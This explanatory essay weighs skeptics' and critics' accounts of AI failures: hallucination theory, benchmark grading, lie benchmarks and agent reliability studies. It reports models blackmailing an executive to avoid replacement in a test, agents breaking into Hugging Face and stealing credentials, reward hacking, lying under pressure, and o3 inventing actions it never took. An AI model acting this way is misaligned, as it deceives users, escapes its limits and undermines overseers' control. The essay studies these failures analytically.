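# Unreliability or Misaligned Goals: How Skeptics Explain AI Failures

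## What do skeptics mean when they blame unreliability and not goals?

Since 2022, chatbots have invented court cases and scholarly references, and AI models in laboratory tests have written blackmail threats. In July 2026, experimental systems at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Some researchers think the more serious failures show the first machines pursuing goals their makers did not choose. Skeptics think the systems are unreliable because they make things up and break when a setting changes slightly, and that the harm comes mostly from people who trust them anyway.

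### From text predictor to agent

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. To write an answer, a program picks a piece according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the function again. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers that no engineer sets by hand. They come from pretraining, in which an automatic procedure runs the model over a vast body of human writing and adjusts the numbers to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. This value is high when the model makes a confident wrong guess and close to zero when it makes a confident right one. The formula does not measure truth, but the model learns to produce true statements because much human writing is accurate. Prospect's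 *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) uses this to explain why models are so often right and yet sometimes cite books that do not exist.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from people choosing between two answers. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, people seem to prefer polite, encouraging answers that agree with them, so models trained on human scores learn to flatter, and sometimes to fake work they cannot do (Mitchell 2025, *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎*, the Chinese edition of her *Science* column on why chatbots lie).

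An agent is a language model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a task with little human help. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan use the word "scaffold" for the code, prompts and tooling that give the model memory and connect it to its surroundings. Typically, the model outputs a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next step. A mistaken command to delete files therefore takes effect as soon as the scaffold runs it, whereas an invented reference in a chat does no harm until a person relies on it.

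### Three claims that need different evidence

Skeptics tend to make three claims together. The first is that most known failures are confabulation (a fluent false statement that requires no aim to deceive, also known as hallucination), brittleness (failure after small changes in wording, format or setting that should not matter) or poor generalization to cases unlike the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*. Software from the company Epic for predicting sepsis in hospital patients looked accurate when the company validated it, but it missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied on information that would not exist yet when a hospital needed the warning.

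Skeptics argue that an unintended goal isn't needed to explain what causes such failures. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan and Mitchell discuss a small case in which Mitchell asked ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant and told her there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and had no access to the picture. Its statement looks like a brazen lie, but the chatbot could not see what it was describing.

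Skeptics also claim that the main safety problem is overtrust, meaning that people rely on a system more than its performance warrants. The programmer Simon Willison came close to this position in 2023. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, he agreed that models are "fancy matrix arithmetic" without intent but still defended the word "lie". He argued that science fiction had taught the public to expect a computer that is never wrong, and that a blunt warning would protect people better than a correct one. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) likewise states that confusion about what a system can do leads to overreliance, which leads to harm.

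A fair count of incidents could settle the claim about the record but not the claim about causes, because the same false report can come from a model that lacks the information or from one that was rewarded in training for pleasing reports. Priorities depend on severity as well as frequency. If 99 failures in 100 were invented citations and the other was an attack on a hospital network, the attack might still deserve most of the attention.

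Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, holds this sort of mixed position. In *LLMs*, Marcus (2025) wrote that models "confabulate, nonstop" but do not strictly lie, since they have no intentions. In the same post he called the use of language models as agents "an accident waiting to happen". He reasoned that a model that wants nothing can still issue instructions that kill someone if another system carries them out. His complaint is that developers cannot control what their models do, and warning users would not fix that. If overtrust also includes a company's decision to connect an unreliable model to powerful tools, then nearly every AI accident counts as overtrust, and the claim about priorities no longer helps anyone decide what to work on first.

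### Systems that do not work, and a technology that is normal

The skeptical account is older than ChatGPT. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens by stating that deployed AI systems often do not work. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm, for example, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One person it flagged went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. The paper examines 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed, selected from a journalists' database of over 800. It sorts the failures into impossible tasks (such as reading criminality from a face), engineering failures, failures that appear after deployment, and false or inflated claims about what a product can do.

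"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" criticizes an assumption it finds among AI's critics as well as its promoters, that the systems work. It treats fears about AI alignment as the extreme case, since worrying that AI will work too well requires assuming that it works at all. Such fears, it argues, presume that the industry can get a system to carry out any clearly stated objective, and that the only remaining difficulty is choosing the right one.

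Raji and colleagues selected the 283 cases for technical failure, so the cases show many ways a product can fail but not what share of failures are technical. The argument about alignment also has a gap. One version of the worry is that developers cannot give a system the objective they state, and end up with a capable system that pursues a slightly different one. This version assumes the system is capable, which was easier to doubt in 2022. In May 2026, in a critique of a Google demonstration, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

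"AI as Normal Technology" is the fullest statement of the skeptical outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, in contrast to a separate species with a will of its own. This description relies on what they call the "capability-reliability gap". The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but that took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap as a major barrier to useful agents, even for simple tasks such as booking travel.

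Narayanan and Kapoor's essay defines a misaligned AI as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. Unlike a system that has an accident, a misaligned one works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk is unknown and may turn out to be zero. Similarly, when astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, the answer was already fixed and further measurement would reveal it. An analyst's 10% estimate for nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects a future that nobody can yet know. Narayanan and Kapoor think the misalignment risk may be zero because organizations try systems out on small matters before large ones. If a robot sent to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignores traffic laws or steals, they expect its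 owner to shut it down long before anyone lets a similar system near a consequential decision.

That reasoning works for faults that show up in trials. A system that behaves well only during trials would pass them, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. Much of the reassurance about trials therefore depends on a forecast of how well detection will keep up. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, disputes the asteroid comparison and argues that the uncertainty about AI is closer to the uncertainty about nuclear war. It also objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and is weak evidence about AI itself. This is a sound objection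 to the word "normal", but it does not bear on the capability-reliability gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't treat overtrust as the top risk. If AI is normal technology, they write, systemic risks such as inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power become more important, and these arise when people and organizations use AI to advance their own interests. So even the best-known skeptical text only partly supports the claim about priorities, because it shifts attention away from runaway machines but mostly towards the people who own and use them.

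### No goals, incoherent goals, or goals that do not matter

Skeptics who blame unreliability hold at least three different views about goals. Marcus and Mitchell come closest to saying that models have none. Mitchell finds it hard to believe that models have humanlike beliefs, desires or intentions, and attributes their misconduct to habits learned from pretraining and human feedback. Her main example is a test by the AI company Anthropic. The testers told a model to play "Alex", an AI that handles a company's email and whose ultimate purpose is American industrial competitiveness. They then supplied messages that revealed a plan to replace Alex, along with evidence that the chief executive was having an affair. Almost every model in the tests threatened the executive. Mitchell argues that the prompt gave the model a stock science-fiction role and made the means of blackmail obvious. The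 Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports that she made the same argument in September 2025 against newspaper columns about chatbots with hidden agendas, attributing the chatbots' behavior to training data.

How far this explanation goes depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a felt wish, few people on any side need to claim that models have one. In a weaker sense, a goal is an aim that organizes behavior. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, because it varies its moves with the opponent's but keeps working toward the same result. A misaligned goal is such an aim that developers or users did not intend. Role-play explains where the blackmail came from, but it does not rule out a misaligned goal, because a character's aim can guide a series of emails as well as a sincere one could. Mitchell does not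 treat the matter as harmless, either. She wants AI systems to remain under human control and supervision, and she sides with researchers who oppose building fully autonomous agents.

Marcus kept to his diagnosis after the break-in at Hugging Face. In an interview with PBS on 31 August 2026 (Brangham and Norris, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*), he agreed that the systems were getting more powerful, but called them "fundamentally not actually that smart" and said that nobody can tell them not to steal credentials and expect them to understand. He mostly blamed OpenAI's weak monitoring. He also read out a message in which an agent described its own attack as "arguably unauthorized". As Marcus would say, a model can produce those words without understanding them, but the message makes it harder to argue that the agent was working without the relevant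 rule.

Another view is that models may have goals but pursue them incoherently, so they fail in scattered ways and seldom push hard in one wrong direction. The researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that smarter systems tend to be less coherent. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about reinforcement learning that optimizes a single score over a long period. They cite an agent in a boat-racing game that circled forever, hitting the same targets to collect points, and never headed for the finish line. They expect that in open-ended real settings, agents built this way "will be more ineffective than they will be dangerous". A skilled and sustained attack by an agent trained to chase a score would be strong evidence against this prediction.

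The remaining view sets the question of goals aside. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the primary defenses against both misuse and misalignment lie downstream of the model, in better cybersecurity, hardened infrastructure and institutional checks on important decisions. If the same defenses stop both a criminal using AI and a misaligned agent, a policymaker doesn't need to know which one is the threat. No experiment on a model's inner aims could overturn this position, but repeated failure of the defenses would. Skeptics are not the only ones who set inner states aside. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that treats deception by AI as a serious danger, focuses on whether a system does what people would call deceptive in a human, and leaves beliefs and goals to an appendix.

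### The case against the skeptics

Opponents reply that much apparent incompetence may be learned, and that some recorded behavior is too skilled to be called "error". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, traces deception to developers training models to imitate or please people, as Communications of the ACM reports. Mitchell names nearly the same causes, but Bengio sees them as a reason to expect strategy as well as mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Prospect, goes further and says that he and others are "pretty sure" that models have told falsehoods they knew to be false. Opponents' best evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face. Schneier and Raghavan's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) says the intrusion looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group, with captured credentials and thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI's *The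 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its own models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. According to *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, the contributing patterns that OpenAI identified included reward hacking (earning a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the score), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and agents adopting one another's goals. Opponents say that a system that merely lacked the skill for its task would have stopped or flailed, whereas these agents found another way in. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* therefore prioritizes loss of control, which it thinks could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

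## Why do language models state falsehoods, and is any of it lying?

A false answer to a plain factual question is the simplest failure for testing the skeptics' account. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors first to pretraining and then to the way developers grade models afterwards. Neither part of this explanation requires the model to intend to deceive anyone.

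### Why matching text produces errors

The mathematical argument generously assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. All the plausible statements of some kind are divided into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A base model (a model after pretraining only) gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

Now give the same model the job of judging statements. Half of them come from the same source as the training text and half are random picks from E, and the model has to pick out the valid ones. It can do this without further training if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share it misjudges err_iiv, for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

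err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Apart from the two corrections at the end, then, a model generates errors at least twice as often as it misjudges statements.

The proof starts with the errors that the model accepts. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of E that the model accepts is at most the total probability it gives to those errors. The share of valid text that it rejects is at most the total probability it gives to everything at or below the cutoff, plus δ. That total covers any errors below the cutoff and the rejected valid statements, which contribute at most |V|/|E| because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Since the test is half valid and half false, the two shares add up to twice err_iiv, which is therefore at most err + |V|/|E| + δ.

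The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The other correction, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and those statements' share of the training distribution. It is a weak measure of calibration. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, for example, it rains on 30% of those days. Pretraining keeps δ small because it lowers the average of −log p. If the model gave these statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower that average further.

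Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model that always names a date gives all 365 dates equal probability. Each date's probability is 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the correct one, and gets half the test wrong. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

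Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can tell correct text from incorrect text and rarely makes mistakes in them. Other errors occur because a model is poor at the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues point out that models receive text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count without spelling out the word first.

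For arbitrary facts, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" connects the error rate to the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This builds on an idea from Alan Turing that if many of the species in a naturalist's sample turn up only once, many more are probably still unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the paper predicts that base models will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full theorem lowers this bound by subtracting δ, which measures the model's miscalibration, 2/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the last two terms subtract about 2 percentage points, which leaves a guarantee of 18% before subtracting δ. With one million, they subtract more than 12. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear many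 times in the data.

The theorem applies only to models that stay calibrated, so it does not support some skeptics' conclusion that fabrication is inherent to language models. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never errs, but it is badly calibrated as measured by δ. Later training can also make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

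The theory also can't show whether a model has information that contradicts its statement. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on a 2024 version of the framework, notes that the older version has no semantic notion of truth. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. The theory helps the skeptics in one respect, since it explains errors without assuming a motive. But it can't rule out that some falsehoods from a finished chatbot have one.

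### Why guessing survives later training

Developers try to train confabulation out of the base model, and they partly succeed. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading limits their progress. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better strategy. If the test instead deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, a guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" is better. In general, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

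| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected value of a 20% guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with an invented detail. Such grading can rank a model that makes more errors above one that makes fewer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of this work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher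 on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Other measurements also show that how often a model abstains strongly affects how often it hallucinates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models with questions from a database of linked facts. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the reference descriptions in 38.80% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.00% and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more. However, GPT-5-Mini declined to answer 49.67% of the questions, and a user who needs answers may not regard that as reliable.

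Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and they put much of the responsibility on public leaderboards. But developers still choose what to reward in their own training, whatever the leaderboards measure. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, also acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations contribute indirectly, by influencing which data, methods and models a developer keeps.

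Bad grading doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because models still guess too often when they are told a better scoring rule. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues added such a rule to each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But under the rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. Either the models overestimated their chances of being right or they guessed out of habit.

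It helped to have each model answer twice, compare its answers and abstain if they disagreed. This makes sense given the birthday example, where the invented date changed from one attempt to the next. When the questions did not mention the scoring rule, this simple method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the rule, the method raised scores at every penalty.

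### How often models confabulate now

Published hallucination rates in 2026 range from under 4% to 86%, mostly because they count different things. The highest comes from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test measures how often a model invents an answer when it doesn't have the right one. In *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, karozieminski reports April 2026 rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and makes up answers to 34 of the other 40 has a rate of 85%, although only 34 of its 100 replies are false. A very knowledgeable model can therefore do badly on this measure.

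Language models sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 outputs from each of five models and found that the share of package mentions with invented names ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). The best model in a comparable 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The best rate therefore hardly changed in two years, although several of the 2026 models were small, cheap ones and none was the strongest available. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest rate per output, 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts.

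In reports called system cards, developers distinguish several failures that the public calls hallucination. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) explains that Anthropic publishes no single rate but separately measures false facts, invented inputs (such as the contents of a file the model never received), failure to correct a user's false premise, and statements that contradict the model's stated belief. The 92% in the headline is therefore compatible with the same model's 36% on AA-Omniscience.

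According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an earlier system card, Anthropic has graded factual questions by a net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, which is the 1-point penalty from the table above. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports results on closed-book questions, where the model cannot look anything up. The model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error, although accuracy alone would have shown an improvement.

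### Telling a lie from a mistake

A model is accurate when its beliefs match the facts, and honest when its statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is made to get someone to accept it as true. Anthropic used a looser definition in its work on lie detection, where a model lies if it generates statements it believes to be false. Under either definition, researchers need some measure of a model's beliefs to tell whether it is lying.

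Ren and colleagues treat a belief as a stable answer to a neutral question. Their benchmark, MASK, has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable proposition such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the researchers record no belief and so cannot count a lie. They also give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Another language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. A reply under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but evasive replies don't count. On 150 examples that the researchers labeled by hand, their labels agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

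*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) tabulates six forms of this pressure, including asking a model to stand by a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods and write disinformation. Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models are now old, but developers still use the test. The MASK section of Anthropic's September 2026 card describes the new model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The new model more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged them to be low-harm.

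Ignorance cannot explain the falsehoods in MASK, because the model consistently gave a different answer when nobody pressured it. Skeptics therefore cannot attribute every falsehood to a lack of the right information. But the results don't show that models lie for purposes of their own, because Ren and colleagues wrote the intent to mislead into the prompts and did not check for it in the model. A model that writes a false press statement on request may be following instructions, in which case the purpose belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. Adding a line that told the model to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2% and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8%, so instructions have some influence, though far from complete control.

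Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match), while honesty fell (−0.60). This doesn't prove that scaling makes models more prone to lying. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, and only a model with a consistent answer can lie by MASK's definition, so part of the decline may come from the scoring. Larger models may also be better at following pressure prompts. But the result shows that a developer can't infer honesty from a rising accuracy score.

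Researchers can also ask the model afterwards whether it lied. Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o a follow-up question intended to remove the pressure, and its reports of having lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of clear cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can reread the conversation and label a false statement a lie even if it didn't represent the statement as false when making it.

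OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports its results on five hallucination tests. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. In another 11%, it confessed to a hallucination it had not made. About a fifth of its confessions were wrong, so some of its apparent candor may be a trained readiness to confess. Still, it flagged most of its hallucinations afterward, which suggests that the model often has usable signs of error after it confabulates.

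### Claims of actions never taken

Falsehoods are hardest to classify as errors or lies when a model is describing itself. In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in more than 1,000 conversations. *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025) describes one in which o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. o3 had no access to a laptop. When users challenged claims like this, it often produced elaborate justifications. Transluce found similar behavior in the earlier models o1 and o3-mini. On OpenAI's test of facts about people, o3 hallucinated in response to 33% of questions, compared with 16% for o1, even though o3 was the more capable model.

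Some users took this as more than error. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who complained that o3 tried to sneak fabricated information into his email drafts and called it the "first model for which I can feel the misalignment". The word "sneak" implies an intent to deceive, which is the point in dispute. The same email could come from a model that hides an invention from its user or from one that only fills a gap with plausible text.

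One ordinary explanation is that models imitate human writing. Programmers often say that they ran some code on their laptop, so a model that continues text in a programmer's voice will tend to say so too. Transluce also suggested that reinforcement learning may play a part. If training rewards only the final answer, a confident guess sometimes earns the reward, and nothing penalizes a false story about how the model arrived at it. Transluce also noted that OpenAI's system discarded these models' working notes between turns, so when a user asked where a number had come from, the model had no record of it. Training may have favored inventing a history over admitting this.

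The missing record is exactly the kind of explanation skeptics give, since the model lacks the information and fills the gap, much as in Mitchell's case of the elephant picture. Developers can test this explanation by restoring the notes, which should make the false histories rare. If the histories persisted even when the model had an accurate record in front of it, learned bluffing would be a better explanation than ignorance.

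### Trained towards a score that nobody wanted

Skeptics are right that the grading account doesn't require intent. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam isn't trying to mislead the examiner, and a model need not even be aware that it is being tested. But the account also describes a system that developers optimized for a score that rewarded something users did not want. Kalai and colleagues themselves call the evaluations "not aligned". In the 2026 paper, they present hallucination as an unintended outcome of training objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Critics of the skeptics describe misalignment in much the same way, and reward hacking is closely related. Evidence for the grading account therefore isn't simply evidence against misalignment.

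It also does not show a misaligned goal. A process that selects for high scores can produce only a habit, such as always naming a date when asked for one. A system with a goal would adjust its behavior to circumstances in order to reach that goal. The experiment with stated penalties can roughly distinguish the two, because a system that pursued its score skillfully would have stopped guessing once guessing lost it points. The four models did guess less, so their answering was not a fixed reflex, but they still guessed far more than was good for their scores. For simple factual questions, the results fit a poorly adjusted habit of answering better than a skilled pursuit of points.

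MASK shows that models will contradict the answers they give under neutral prompts when a prompt gives them a reason to. Whether training can supply such a reason without any prompt is a separate question, and better factual knowledge would not settle it. Anthropic's September card reports that its new model was less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task, but less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. A developer who tracked only a combined rate of false statements could see it fall and miss an increase in falsehoods the model had the information to avoid.

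## How dependable are AI agents on ordinary tasks?

Averages can be as misleading about an agent's actions as about a chatbot's statements. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails on the same fifth every time, so its owner learns to do those tasks by hand. The other may fail on any task on any day. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to measure this difference, which is central to what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. Across these models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only a little. This is probably the best quantitative evidence skeptics have about agents.

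### How the study tested reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants look at more than average success. Rabanser and colleagues took four properties from these engineers' standards. Consistency means an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness means it keeps working when harmless details change or a tool breaks. Predictability means its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety, which the study defines narrowly, covers how often an agent breaks operating rules and how much harm could follow.

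The study used two benchmarks. From GAIA, the researchers took 165 questions that most people could answer with a web browser, some files and enough time, although the hardest take six or more steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customer service for a simulated customer, using a bookings database and a rulebook, and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% accuracy on the original tasks and 71.8% on the verified ones, so some apparent failures came from errors in the test.

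The protocol called for five runs of each task. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so that the model would always pick the most probable next piece of text. Even at this setting, tiny rounding differences and changes in server load can make repeated runs differ. The researchers also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated tool failures, and with renamed data fields and different date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records for broken rules, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check.

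### What a consistency score means

If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)². The study averages these scores over all tasks.

| Successful runs out of 5 | p | (2p − 1)² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1 |

An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt will succeed at least once in five tries 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2⁵), but all five times only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A company that shows the best of five attempts can make this agent look almost perfect, while a customer who uses it once a day from Monday to Friday will see it fail at least once in most weeks. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks would score 80% by either measure.

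The study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795. These figures seem to come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, because 47 successes in 78 runs is 60.3%, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9, so a score of 0.795 means that 20 tasks ended the same way every time and six did not.

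Some older figures exaggerate the problem. *New Paper*, the team's announcement of an earlier version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. A statistical error in the original formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five scored the same as an even split. The team corrected the error in the final version.

An agent that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than that of ten other agents. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as the questions got harder, probably because they failed the hard ones every time. The score can't show why an agent fails, because a model that lacks a skill and a model that skillfully does the wrong thing would both score 1 if they failed every time.

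Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score depends partly on raw accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1, but one with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64.

### What improved and what barely did

The table uses the dashboard's figures to compare the four most accurate agents with the four least accurate. It shows each group's simple average across both benchmarks. The best possible score on every measure is 1.

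| Measure | Four most accurate | Four least accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Same order of actions on repeated runs | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence matches success rate | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| More confidence in successes than in failures | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy kept after tool failures | 0.98 | 0.98 |
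| Accuracy kept after format changes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Calibration improved most, though unevenly. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between an agent's confidence and its success rate. This gap was 64 percentage points for the worst agent and 7 for the best. But most agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

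Agents remained much worse at telling which of their own attempts had succeeded. To measure this, the researchers paired every success with every failure and calculated the share of pairs in which the agent had been more confident in the success. Guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent on the dashboard (80.0% accuracy) scored only 0.54. A user could use its confidence to estimate how often it would be right, but not to decide which results to check. The ability to tell successes from failures generally improved in newer models on τ-bench, but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

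Compliance with rules improved too. The worst agent broke at least one rule in a third of its tasks, compared with 1% for the best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. But the violations that remained were not clearly milder. Nine of the 15 agents scored below 0.5 for severity, meaning their average violation was rated worse than medium harm. The study also can't detect very rare disasters. Even a perfect record over 130 independent runs would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 2.3%. By comparison, aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

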